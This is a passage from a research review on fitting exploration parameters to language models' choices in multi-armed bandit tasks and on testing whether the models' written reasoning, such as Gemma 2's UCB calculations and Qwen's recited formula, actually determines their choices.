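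Labels can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) sorts traces into episodes such as analysis, exploration, execution and verification, where "exploration" means trying out ideas for a solution. A model can do a lot of that in its trace and still choose the arm with the best average every time. Labels are also broad when the question is broad. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) prints the prompt its researchers used to have GPT-4.1 analyse traces. The prompt covers a count of strategy switches, which a second coder can check, but also a free description of the reasoning strategy, which could again come back as "balances exploration and exploitation".

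A more serious problem arises when the coder knows the choice. Wurgaft and colleagues' prompt included the participant's answer, which could lead a coder to read an unclear passage as a step towards that answer. In a bandit task, a coder who knows that the model picked the less-played arm may label a vague trace "less known". The labels will then agree with φ because both come from the choices.

Hiding the choice only partly solves this. Gemini's reason names machine 1, so anyone who reads the reason knows the choice. A model will also tend to write "I've played this one less" in rounds where it is about to pick the less-played arm. Reason and choice would then match round by round even if the reason had no influence on the choice. It is safer to code the traces from one set of games and compare the counts with φ fitted to another set. The comparison works best between different models, since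 runs of the same model differ little. In Zhang and colleagues' two-armed task, the estimated standard deviation of φ was 0.26 across runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash with written reasoning, compared with 0.85 across people.

Sometimes the coder doesn't have the full text. To save computing time, *Semantic Bandits* (2026) limited the OLMo and Qwen models to 150 thinking tokens but left Gemini's thinking unlimited. If the decisive reason comes last, as in Gemini's slot-machine trace, such a limit could cut it off. A provider's summary of the reasoning creates a similar problem, because a coder can't tell whether the model or the summarizer supplied the word "uncertain".

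### Extracting the numbers

Some traces contain the values that a behavioural equation would otherwise have to estimate. The analyst takes these numbers from the text, checks them against the reward history and uses them in place of the equation's own values Q to predict the model's choices. Researchers have extracted UCB values in this way from traces by Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

The values a model writes down can rule out some learning rules before its choices are analysed. Gemini listed machine 1's payouts as −8 and −6 and gave its value as −7. If it received them in that order, a delta-rule learner that starts from zero would value the machine at 8α² − 14α, which never falls below about −6.1 for any learning rate α. No such learner could have arrived at −7. The plain average of the two payouts is −7, so the written value fits an averaging rule. A prompt that asked for "your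 current estimate of each machine" in every round would provide many more of these tests.

However, many traces contain no usable numbers. The ChatGPT trace that Zhang and colleagues print includes the payouts and a remark that machine 1 "seems to have a higher average", but no computed average. Gemini computed both averages but gave no number for how much it valued learning about machine 1, so the analyst can extract Q from its trace but not φ. Summaries can also omit or round numbers.

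A model may also write down a number and then not use it. When the values extracted from its text and the equation's values rank the arms in the same order, the choice doesn't show which set the model used. For Gemini's two machines, the written averages differ by 1.33 points and the Kalman filter's values by 1.18, so the two sets lead to almost the same prediction. Rounds in which the two sets rank the arms differently are far more useful for telling which set the model used.

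### From phrases to parameters

When a trace contains reasons but no numbers, the analyst has to decide which parameter each phrase describes. For each common type of phrase, the table lists the most natural reading, a rival reading and a round in which the two predict different choices.

| Phrase | Natural reading | Rival reading | Round that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have tried this one less" | φ above zero | Repetition (ρ), if the model has just played that arm | The less-played arm trails slightly and was not the last choice |
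| "Recent results matter more" | High α | Win-stay-lose-shift | The last payout was a loss, but the other arm's latest payout was worse |
| "I will stay with it" | ρ above zero | Plain value-following | The arm just played has fallen behind |
| "It has the higher average" | High β, with averages as values | UCB | The other arm trails slightly but has far fewer plays |
| "I'll try something different" | Low β | φ above zero, or ρ below zero | The same position many times over, to see whether the choices scatter or favour the less-known arm |
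| "This one is too unpredictable" | Dislike of variable payouts, which has no parameter in the equation | φ below zero | Both arms have equal numbers of plays, but one has more variable payouts |

"I will stay with it" is the most ambiguous phrase in the list. In the ChatGPT trace, the model wrote "I have a strong inclination to choose machine 1 again", which sounds like perseveration. But it gave the higher average as its reason, and machine 1 was so far ahead that perseveration and value-following predict the same choice. If the trace came from GPT-4o mini, value-following is the more likely reading, because Zhang and colleagues estimated that model's ρ at −0.10 when it wrote out its reasoning, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a ρ of 1.94 under the same prompt. Leaving uncertainty aside, a model with that value would usually stay with the machine it had just played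 until that machine trailed by more than 1.94 points. We can distinguish a habit of staying from a preference for the better machine only in rounds where the last machine played is behind.

Suppose a model states that "recent results matter more", and machine A has paid 10, 10, 10 and then 2, while machine B has paid 7 twice. A has the higher average, 8 to 7. But a delta-rule learner with α = 0.9 and initial values of zero would value A at 2.8 and B at 6.9, so it would prefer B. If the model keeps choosing A in situations like this, its choices contradict its stated strategy.

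How "I have tried this one less" relates to φ depends on the task. In the two-armed task, the filter's uncertainty S depends only on how often the player has chosen an arm, so the phrase describes the preference that φ measures. When payoffs drift, S also grows while an arm goes unplayed, so a model that truthfully reports preferring the arm with fewer plays could get a negative φ, as UCB did. In that task, "I haven't tried this one lately" would better match a positive φ.

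Gemini's remark that machine 2's payouts varied more is harder to turn into a prediction, because it didn't indicate whether this counted for or against the machine. The variability might lead a model to choose machine 2 more often, to learn about it, or less often, to avoid risk. The filter assumes that both machines' payouts vary equally, so neither effect has its own parameter, and the fit would have to account for it through β, φ or ρ.

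### Writing the strategy as a program

A more demanding method is to write the stated strategy as a short program and calculate how probable it makes the recorded choices. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (Correa, Griffiths and Daw, 2024) provides a suitable format, in which each strategy has one function that updates a memory after every reward and another that turns the memory into a choice. Win-stay-lose-shift doesn't need to update its memory, because the last choice and reward are enough. A slightly longer program keeps a running count of the evidence for each arm and plays the arm with the most. Correa and colleagues searched for programs that were both simple and well rewarded, so their results show which strategies are worth using. Testing a stated strategy instead requires scoring its program on a player's actual choices.

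Gemini's reasoning could be written as a program that tracks each machine's average and number of plays. If the averages differ by less than m points, the program chooses the machine with fewer plays; otherwise it chooses the one with the higher average. Gemini called machine 2 "slightly better" when its average was 1.33 points higher, so m must be larger than 1.33, but the trace gives no upper limit. The analyst has to fix m in advance or estimate it from other games.

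The program also needs an error rate ε. Without one, a single choice that breaks the rule would reduce the likelihood of the whole series to zero. With two arms, each choice that follows the program has probability 1 − ε and each other choice has probability ε. If a share h of the choices follows the program and ε is set to 1 − h, the average log probability per choice is

h ln h + (1 − h) ln(1 − h)

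A program that predicts 90 percent of choices scores −0.325, slightly better than the −0.334 that Zhang and colleagues report for Gemini 2.0 Flash with written reasoning, using the equation with β, φ and ρ. But Gemini also played the machine with the higher average in 91 percent of rounds, so a purely greedy program would score about −0.30, provided the 91 percent covers the same rounds as the fit. Predicting 90 percent of choices does not support the stated strategy if a greedy program predicts more. The two programs differ only when the averages are close and the better machine has had more plays, so the analyst should compare them on those rounds.

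One sentence can also be translated into several programs. "I go with the machine that has paid the most" could refer to the total or to the average. If one machine has paid 5 points three times and the other has paid 9 points once, the first has the higher total but the second has the higher average. The analyst should write both versions and report both scores, since picking the better-scoring one after seeing the choices would give the statement an unfair advantage. A program may also apply to only part of a game. Maggi et al. (2024) treat explicit rules as candidate strategies that a subject may try out and drop while learning, and a language model could change its rule in the same way.

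Language models can also write the programs. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used data from 72 people who had thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. LLaMA-3.1-70B proposed programs to explain each person's choices, either from the choices alone or from the choices and the person's words. The researchers scored the programs on ten further choices that were not in the prompt. Programs written using the words fitted better for 59.7 percent of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4 percent, the best program written using the words belonged to a different family from the best one written without them. Many of these changes were from programs that compare the two options directly to programs that first calculate a combined value for each option.

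This is good evidence that people's words can add information beyond their choices, but the test was not strict. The search used the ten further choices to guide its revisions, and Xie and colleagues reported the best of ten searches for each person, so those choices were not fully independent of the selection. Repeated searches based on choices alone may also end in different families, which would account for part of the 69.4 percent. A direct test of a stated strategy would give the program writer only the words and score the first program that runs. Otherwise the program may succeed because of the choices in the prompt.

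### Asking for the number

The simplest method is to ask the model for the parameter value, for example "What was your learning rate, from 0 to 1?" Nobody has to convert the answer into a number, and it looks directly comparable with the fitted value. Researchers have similarly asked models how much weight they give to different attributes of an option.

Ericsson and Simon warn that if a question with fixed answers doesn't match how a person thinks about the task, the person has to infer an answer, and the answer itself doesn't reveal this. Similarly, a language model that compares plain averages has no constant learning rate, but it can still answer "0.1", a common textbook value. The analyst also needs to check what the fitted parameter measures, since Li and colleagues' "learning rate" measures retention and Zhang and colleagues' procedure doesn't estimate a learning rate.

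Asking the model about a concrete case avoids the technical term. Suppose a machine has averaged 50 points over ten plays and now pays 80. If the model's new estimate is 65, it has moved halfway to the new payout, which corresponds to α = 0.5. An answer of 53 is ambiguous, since it fits α = 0.1 but is also close to the new average of 52.7. Asking again about a machine with a hundred plays separates the two, because a learner with α = 0.1 would still answer 53, while the average would be only 50.3. For φ and ρ, which are in points, the model could be asked how far ahead the other machine would have to be before it switched.

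Questions about hypothetical situations turn a vague claim into a number, but Ericsson and Simon classify the answers as reports that rely on inference. The model may solve the arithmetic problem in the question but use a different rule when it makes its choices. Its answer is a prediction to test against those choices.

### One choice by Gemini, worked through

The Gemini trace shows that a single choice can test very little. Zhang and colleagues label the trace only "Gemini", so the calculation assumes it came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they tested in April 2025.

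After n payouts that add up to T, the Kalman filter described earlier gives

Q = (T/10) / (0.01 + n/10)

S = 1 / √(0.01 + n/10)

Machine 1 has two payouts that add up to −14, so Q = −1.4/0.21 = −6.67 and S = 2.18. Machine 2 has three payouts that add up to −17, so Q = −1.7/0.31 = −5.48 and S = 1.80. Machine 1's Q is therefore 1.18 points lower than Machine 2's, and its uncertainty is 0.39 higher.

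With the values fitted to Gemini 2.0 Flash with written reasoning (β = 0.297, φ = 1.669, ρ = 1.936), the lead in uncertainty is worth 0.64 points, which leaves machine 1 behind by 0.54 points. Multiplying −0.54 by β gives −0.16, which the softmax turns into a 0.46 probability of choosing machine 1. The table compares this prediction with those from two other sets of parameters: the same values with φ set to zero, which removes the stated reason, and the values fitted to the model when it answered without reasoning (β = 0.262, φ = −0.114, ρ = 1.104).

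| Probability of choosing machine 1 | Without ρ | Last choice was machine 1 | Last choice was machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Fit with reasoning, φ set to zero | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Fit without reasoning | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The stated reason raises the probability of the choice by only about five percentage points. Without the repetition term, machine 1 is 1.11 times as likely with the uncertainty bonus as without it. If both versions of the model seemed equally plausible beforehand, the version with the bonus now has a probability of 53 percent. The previous choice, which isn't mentioned in the trace, changes the probability of choosing machine 1 by 28 points. If the previous choice was machine 2, choosing machine 1 fits slightly better with the parameters from the condition without reasoning. If the trace came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with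 a high thinking budget, that model's fitted values would give machine 1 a probability of 0.42 without the repetition term.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the bonus would take about 660 rounds like this one on average, even if β were known exactly and repetition played no part. A better position would need far fewer. Correa and colleagues describe a task for people that begins with four forced choices, so that the experimenter controls how much the player knows about each machine. Suppose that three of these plays go to one machine and one to the other, and that the two estimates come out equal. The fitted bonus then gives the less-played machine a 0.65 probability of being chosen, compared with 0.50 without the bonus, and about 70 such rounds would be enough. To balance out repetition, the experimenter can make each machine the last forced play equally often. The experimenter can also rerun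 the same position as often as necessary with a language model, which isn't possible with a person.

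## Whether the choice follows the reasoning written before it

A model can work out which arm is best and then pick a different one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, calculate a value for every arm before each choice. In most rounds, the model's choice did not match its calculations, a result they call the knowing-doing gap. Most of the mismatches come from one kind of mistake, so the result is narrower than the name suggests.

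### Asking Gemma 2 to run UCB

The model played 64 bandit games of 50 rounds each, in which the arms were coloured buttons. The prompt told it to act according to UCB. In each round it had to write down the algorithm, compute the UCB value of every button (approximately if necessary) and then choose by those values. It could use up to 2,048 tokens per round, eight times the limit in the study's other games, and it put its values between tags so that a program could extract them. In the trace that the paper prints, the model wrote the formula as

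UCB = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. An untried button has n = 0, so its value is infinite. UCB therefore presses every button once before it repeats any.

Schmied and colleagues scored each round twice. For "knowing", they recomputed the true UCB values from the history and counted the trace as correct if the button with the highest written value was also the one with the highest true value. They didn't require the numbers to be right, because the model often got logarithms and square roots wrong. For "doing", they called a choice optimal if it had the highest UCB value of all buttons and greedy if it had the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried. A choice that met both definitions counted as optimal, and one that met neither counted as "other". These are the results as percentages:

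| | Optimal choice | Greedy choice | Other choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect trace | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The paper's introduction says that the model chose greedily in 64 percent of the rounds with a correct trace, while its results section gives 58 percent for what sounds like the same quantity. The preprint that Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) released under the same title contains the same two figures. The table suggests why. All six results add up to about 100, so 58.1 is a share of all rounds, and dividing it by 90.3 gives 64 percent. On that basis, the model made the optimal choice in 24 percent of the rounds with a correct trace. (The paper also gives the share of correct traces as 87 percent in the main text and 89 percent in the appendix, though the top row adds up to 90.3.)

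The model chose better after correct traces than after incorrect ones, when it chose optimally in only 6 percent of rounds. The text may have influenced the choice, but some rounds may also have been easier both to calculate and to play.

### One omission, counted many times

"Greedy" usually means choosing the option with the highest average reward. Here it means choosing the button with the highest UCB value among those already tried. Once the model has tried every button, that button also has the highest UCB value overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. A choice can therefore count as greedy only while at least one button is untried, which the paper doesn't discuss.

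Greedy choices made up 65 percent of all rounds, so in an average game the model left at least one button untried for 33 or more of the 50 rounds. A player following UCB would have tried all ten buttons by round ten. If a model never presses one button, the score can count that single omission again in every later round. The model could then apply UCB perfectly to the other nine buttons and still look greedy throughout.

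The same point weakens the evidence for "knowing". While a button is untried, its infinite value is higher than any other, so applying that rule is enough to make the trace correct. At least 64 percent of the correct traces came from such rounds. These traces show that Gemma could state the rule about untried buttons, but not that it could weigh averages against bonuses.

The printed trace shows where the reasoning goes wrong. After 11 rounds, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and the remaining buttons infinity, with the remark "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest value, and it chose green. (Both finite values are wrong. The correct ones are 1.58 and 1.62, which leaves green only just ahead of blue.)

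In this trace, the choice matches the sentence directly before it, but that sentence's conclusion that green is highest conflicts with the infinite values given earlier. A coder who labelled the stated conclusion would record a match, while a program that extracted the numbers would record a conflict. Schmied and colleagues don't report how often the text had already named the greedy button before the choice, so the gap between knowing and doing may lie largely within the reasoning.

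After choosing, the model wrote that UCB favours green because more observations make its average more reliable. That reverses the rule, which gives a smaller bonus to buttons with more observations. The model could write the formula, but its explanation suggests it didn't understand what the bonus was for.

Answer parsing can't explain much of the gap. A program read the last button named in the required answer format and pressed a random button if it found no valid answer. In ordinary games with ten buttons and written reasoning, the program found no invalid answers from Gemma 2 27B, and the highest rate for any model was 3.2 percent, from Gemma 2 2B. Ties could explain a little more of the gap. When several buttons are untried, UCB may pick any of them, and the paper doesn't say whether all of these choices counted as optimal. If only one did, some good choices were counted as "other".

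Schmied and colleagues report similar findings with stronger prompts, including hints that a button with an infinite value is strictly better than the rest, so a weak instruction may not explain the result. These experiments were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them.

Another result supports the view that untried buttons were the main difficulty. In ordinary games, without the instruction to run UCB, Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once before choosing freely. Performance improved greatly, and Gemma 2 27B nearly matched UCB, according to the preprint.

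### What a failed instruction says about a strategy

The researchers chose the algorithm, so the probe measures how reliably a model carries out a plan, not whether it can describe a strategy of its own. Foster's experiment with prescribed probabilities had the same limit, but it required random choices. UCB involves no randomness, so Gemma's failure needs another explanation.

A model's own strategy might match its choices better, since the model could be describing what it already tends to do. It might also match them worse, since no instruction would tell the model to follow it. The probe can't distinguish between these possibilities. It does show that the words "upper confidence bound" and a table of correct values do not establish that a model is running UCB.

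The conflict does not rule out directed exploration either. If the buttons' average payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and individual payouts vary around them by the same amount, as in the study's medium-noise games, a Kalman filter would estimate green's average payoff in the printed trace at 0.69 with an uncertainty of 0.35, and an untried button's at 0 with an uncertainty of 1. The untried button is then more attractive only if the uncertainty bonus φ exceeds 1.07. Choosing green therefore contradicts UCB, which gives untried buttons an infinite bonus, but it is compatible with a moderate preference for uncertain buttons, such as φ = 0.8.

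### Model size and copied choices

Schmied and colleagues ran the probe only on the 27B model because the 2B and 9B versions struggled to compute the values and put them between the tags. The effect of model size on the gap is therefore unknown. They also measured how many buttons each model tried in ordinary games with no prescribed algorithm. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2B model tried 40 percent of them, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65 percent. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried only 45 percent.

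Even when the researchers extended the games to 100 rounds, the Gemma models they tested, 2B and 27B, still stopped trying new buttons early. Other models showed the same pattern. Llama 3 models tried at most 65 percent of 20 buttons, and Qwen 2.5 models at most 35 percent. Gemma's neglect of untried buttons in the UCB probe thus resembles how it plays without instructions. Its usual behaviour may have persisted even as it wrote out the algorithm.

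That behaviour also depends on wording. When the arms were labelled with numbers instead of colours, Gemma 2 27B tried almost 90 percent of the ten arms. A bandit algorithm does not use the arms' names, so a parameter fitted to the games with colours may not describe the games with numbers.

The smallest model had a different problem. It chose whichever button appeared most often in the prompt, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. To measure this, they generated short histories of 2 to 10 rounds of random choices. They repeated the last choice in each history up to 100 times, then measured the probability that the model gave to each of ten buttons. They classed the model's choices as frequent, greedy or other. If the most frequent button was also the best one so far, they counted choosing it as greedy, so a "frequent" choice always meant passing over a better button.

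Gemma 2 2B made the frequent choice 96 percent of the time, and its certainty rose with more repetitions. The 27B model made that choice only 14 percent of the time and mostly chose greedily instead. Its certainty fell with more repetitions.

Frequency bias resembles perseveration, but the model hadn't made the choices in the history, so it was copying from the prompt rather than repeating its own decisions. The repeated button was also both the most frequent and the most recent, so the experiment can't separate a pull towards common choices from a pull towards the latest one. The repetition bonus ρ represents only the pull towards the latest choice, but in an ordinary game a fit could attribute either habit to it.

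### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning, chose a button and received its payout. Training made the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. Its frequency bias also weakened. For histories with up to ten repetitions, the share of frequent choices fell from 70 to 35 percent, though it stayed high after many repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 for each newly tried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 percent.

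According to the abstract, this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the experiments don't measure that directly. The researchers ran the probe on the 27B model and trained the smaller ones, and they report no probe after training. The trained 2B model explored more, but the results don't show whether its choices agreed better with its calculations.

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the probe before and after training a system of the same name, which answers questions about scientific papers. The training rewards the model for drafting a plan and then following it. Their probe used three arms, again with 64 games of 50 rounds. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, identified the right arm in 13.7 percent of its traces and chose that arm in 41.6 percent of those cases. For the trained model, PaperGuide-7B, the figures were 16.5 and 50.3 percent.

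The share of correct traces is lower than the one third expected from blind guessing among three arms, so random arithmetic errors are an unlikely explanation. Many traces may have contained no usable values, or the model may have repeated the same mistake, for instance about untried arms.

Wang and colleagues interpret the rise from 41.6 to 50.3 percent as a smaller gap. The percentages are based on roughly 440 rounds for the original model and 530 for the trained one. The rounds also differed, because each model produced correct traces in its own games, and the trained model's rounds may have been easier. Comparing either model with Gemma's 24 percent would also be misleading, because having only three arms leaves far less room to neglect untried ones and makes a chance match more likely.

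### A model that settled on its own formula

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a strategy that a model developed itself. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits. The prompt listed how often the player had chosen each arm and that arm's average reward. In one version, the model received a reward of 1 if it chose the same arm as UCB and 0 if it didn't. The researchers gave it no examples of reasoning, so its traces could take any form that led to the rewarded choices.

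The 7B model trained this way on normally distributed payoffs came to recite a formula in 98 percent of its traces:

average reward + C√(ln(n + 1) / n)

In a printed trace, the model calls this formula UCB. Standard UCB uses ln t, where t counts all rounds, instead of ln(n + 1). The difference matters for arms that the player has abandoned. With C = 1, the standard bonus for an arm played twice grows from 1.07 in round 10 to 1.69 by round 300, so the player eventually returns to it. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.74 for as long as the arm goes unplayed, so the player may never return to an arm that starts badly.

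The model called its formula "UCB", but standard UCB predicts that the model will return to neglected arms, while the formula predicts that it often won't. Chen and colleagues found that the formula describes the model's choices better than standard UCB does, so the model's detailed statement of its strategy was more accurate than the name it gave.

However, that comparison omits a strong alternative explanation, which is that the model greedily picks the arm with the best average. Over 300 rounds, the trained model chose that arm 97 percent of the time, so a greedy program would predict nearly all its choices. Even standard UCB chose that arm in 95 percent of its rounds. To show that the model uses its formula, the researchers would need to compare the formula with greedy choice in rounds where the two disagree. When the model departed from its formula, it took the greedy arm more than 86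 percent of the time.

Another measure fits the formula somewhat better. Chen and colleagues counted the games in which a player never chose the best arm again after round 50. The rate was 25 percent for a greedy player, 3.1 percent for UCB and 7.8 percent for the trained model. A rule that explores at first but can abandon an arm permanently should fall between greedy choice and UCB, as the model did. But each player played only 64 games, so the model and UCB differ by three games (five against two).

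The model's arithmetic was also unreliable. In the printed trace, it gave an arm with two plays a bonus of 0.549 instead of 0.741, apparently because it left out the square root. The error made no difference to the choice, since one arm averaged 1.11 and all the others were below −1. In rounds where the arms are closer, such errors help show whether a model uses what it writes.

### When a model ignores its own numbers

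If a model writes a wrong value and then chooses the arm it favours, the text probably influenced the choice. If the model instead chooses the arm the correct values favour, it probably relied on something else. Chen and colleagues say that numerical errors affected the decisions of the model with its own formula, which suggests that it used its written values at least some of the time. They don't report how often its choices agreed with those values.

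They do report this for another model, which they trained on worked examples of UCB calculations. The rewards in its training games were always 0 or 1. When they tested it on games with normally distributed rewards, it had to add negative rewards, which were absent from its training, and it often got the sums wrong. In one set of these games, it did not choose the arm for which it had written the highest value in 78 percent of rounds. Lowering all average rewards by 1 increased that figure to 89 percent, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44 percent.

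With five arms, a choice unrelated to the written values would miss the arm with the highest value about 80 percent of the time. The model missed it 78 percent of the time, so its calculation was almost useless for predicting its choice. Yet on games like those in its training, the same model agreed with UCB in most rounds. A close match between text and choice in familiar games does not guarantee a match elsewhere, even when the traces keep the same format.

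The Qwen model is a stronger case of ignored reasoning than Gemma, because it calculated a ranking and then chose almost independently of it. Gemma didn't follow one clause of an algorithm, but in the printed trace it stated the choice it then made.

### Cutting, editing and replacing a trace

When a model makes an arithmetic error in its reasoning and then chooses badly, the error may not have caused the bad choice, because something about that round may have caused both. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the game history fixed, changing only the reasoning, and letting the model choose again.

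An experimenter can truncate, edit or replace the reasoning trace. Truncating means cutting the trace short and prompting the model to choose immediately. If the model makes the same choice after the first sentence as after the full trace, it probably didn't need the rest of the text. Editing means changing one element, such as an average or the name of the less-played arm, and checking whether the choice changes accordingly. Replacing means substituting a different trace.

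To test whether Gemini's choice follows its reasoning in the slot-machine trace, a researcher would need to remove the trace's last sentence and edit an earlier one, for example by changing machine 2's average from −5.7 to −8.7. The last sentence already names machine 1, so leaving it in would only test whether the model repeats the name. If the written averages matter, the model should choose machine 1 more often after the edit. Detecting a rise in that rate from 46 to 56 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, would take about 400 reruns of each version.

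An unchanged choice doesn't prove that the model failed to process the false average. The history still lists machine 2's payouts, so the model could have used them to correct the error. Truncation has a different weakness, because it removes both the content of the text and the extra processing that comes with writing it. Filler text of the same length can help separate the two effects.

A researcher can avoid introducing false numbers by replacing a reasoning trace with one that the same model wrote for the same history but that led to the other choice. The researcher would again remove the sentence that announces the choice. If the model's choice changes with the replacement trace, the reasoning affects the choice beyond the effect of the history itself.

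### Necessary computation or rationalisation

Researchers disagree about what to expect from such tests. Some think a long trace lets the model do computation it couldn't do otherwise. Korbak and colleagues' account of reasoning as working memory supports this view, as does the finding that small transformers' accuracy fell to chance when researchers erased their written steps. Others think the model's answer is often determined before it starts to write. The classifier that could predict final answers before the first word of reasoning supports this second view.

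Both can be right because they concern tasks of different difficulty. For bandits, the question is how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning. Neither Schmied et al. nor Chen et al. edited individual reasoning traces, but Schmied et al. did remove or restrict the reasoning as a whole.

Without written reasoning, all three Gemma 2 models tried only about 25 percent of ten buttons, compared with 40 to 65 percent when they wrote a trace. Writing therefore changed how they explored. That is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models follow the averages equally well in silence, since following averages and trying new arms are different skills. (Writing also shifts the fitted parameters.)

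The length of the reasoning also affected performance. Schmied and colleagues repeated the training of the 2B model with limits of 16, 64, 256 and 512 tokens per round. With 16 or 64 tokens, the model learned to give short reasons before its choice but did about as badly as a model that gave none. With 512 tokens, it reached the level of the trained 9B model. Short reasons should have helped somewhat if having any reasons were enough, so the result fits the view that the model needs the space to calculate.

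In a further experiment with a contrasting result, Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model to imitate UCB, once on choices with written calculations and once on the choices alone. Both versions came close to UCB's performance, so bandit games of this length evidently don't require written calculation. Whether a model relies on its trace depends on the model and its training, and can't be determined from the task's difficulty.

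Researchers therefore have to test each model separately, which is harder with current commercial systems such as those in Foster's study, whose providers returned only summaries of the reasoning. Researchers can't truncate or edit the hidden reasoning, and editing the summary doesn't affect a choice the model has already made. They can ask the model to reason in its answer and then edit that text, but the model may already have decided in its hidden reasoning. With open-weight models, anyone who runs them can see and change every token before the choice. The experiments above used open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, but both date from 2024.

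## How writing out reasoning changes the fitted parameters

Taking away a model's written reasoning changes its fitted parameters as well as how many arms it tries. In a study first posted in May 2025 and since revised, Zhang and colleagues had the same models play the same games with and without written reasoning. They then fitted the equation with β, φ and ρ to both sets of choices.

### The same games under two instructions

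The basic models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers ran in March and April 2025. The two conditions differed only in the final instruction, which either invited the model to think out loud or told it not to explain. Under each instruction, each model played 300 two-armed games of ten rounds and 15 four-armed games of 300 rounds.

Three other models, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer. For the first two, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed the thinking setting, from low to high for o3-mini and from a zero budget to a high one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 has no such setting, so it played in only one condition.

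The human choices came from two earlier experiments. In the two-armed task, 45 people received a flat fee of $1.50 regardless of their points. In the four-armed task, 31 men, mostly university students, played in the placebo condition of a drug study and received a bonus that depended on their points.

### The uncertainty bonus with two arms

These are the group means for the two-armed task, with less or no reasoning on the left of each arrow and more on the right:

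| Player | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.29 | −0.26 → 0.11 | 0.59 → −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 → 0.30 | −0.11 → 1.67 | 1.10 → 1.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 → 0.32 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 0.52 → 2.02 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 → 0.42 | 1.20 → 2.56 | 3.91 → 4.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 2.41 → 0.24 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The uncertainty bonus φ rose with reasoning in all five models. Without reasoning, the basic models slightly avoided the less-known machine. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 preferred it more strongly than people did, while GPT-4o mini was close to indifferent. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest φ, at 3.61. The repetition bonus ρ clearly rose in DeepSeek-V3 and clearly fell in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its changes in the other models were small relative to their uncertainty.

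The basic models' exploitation rate, the share of rounds in which they pick the machine with the higher average, hardly changed. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 84 to 91 percent. A large change in φ can have little effect on the exploitation rate because the bonus matters mainly in one of the ten rounds. After the first payout, the filter's uncertainty is 3 points for the machine just played and 10 for the untried one. Once the player has tried both, the difference in uncertainty stays below 2 points.

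If the first machine gives 5 points, DeepSeek-V3 has a 15 percent chance of trying the other machine in round two under the parameter values fitted without reasoning, and a 97 percent chance under those fitted with reasoning. The chance rises from 16 to 82 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 19 to 25 percent for GPT-4o mini. A player with the average human parameter values would switch 69 percent of the time.

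The models' regret fits this explanation. Regret is the average number of points a player gives up by not always playing the better machine. Anyone who tries both machines plays the worse one at least once, and so gives up at least 11.3 points on average in this task. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had a regret of about 11 points, so they probably left one machine untried in some games. With reasoning, their regret rose to 15.7 and 16.6 points. The paper's general conclusion that thinking lowers regret therefore doesn't hold for these two models in the short game, where trying the second machine often loses more points than the information gains.

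Predictions of held-out choices also support a real change in φ. When the models write out their reasoning, adding the uncertainty bonus to an equation that contains only the estimated values raises the typical probability it assigns to DeepSeek-V3's choices from 66 to 72 percent, and to Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 67 to 71 percent. Without reasoning, the same addition improves the prediction by less than half a percentage point in all three basic models.

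Whether reasoning appears to make choices more or less random depends on the equation fitted to them. In the full equation, β rises with reasoning in every model, which means less random choices. In the equation that contains only the estimated values, β falls from 0.30 to 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.29 to 0.21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because that equation treats deliberate tries of the less-known machine as noise. If DeepSeek-V3 said that its choices had become less random, that would match the full equation's fit but not the other one's. The full equation is more trustworthy here because it predicts the choices better.

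In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the two-armed task with games of 300 rounds, using the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. They report the same pattern, with more directed and less random exploration when the models reason.

### Four arms with drifting payoffs

In the four-armed task, the average payoffs start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. They then drift from round to round, tending slowly back towards 50. The arm that starts as the worst can later become the best, so a player has to keep checking the other arms.

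| Player | β | φ | ρ | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.094 → 0.044 | −7.98 → −10.46 | 6.56 → 2.40 | 65% → 70% |
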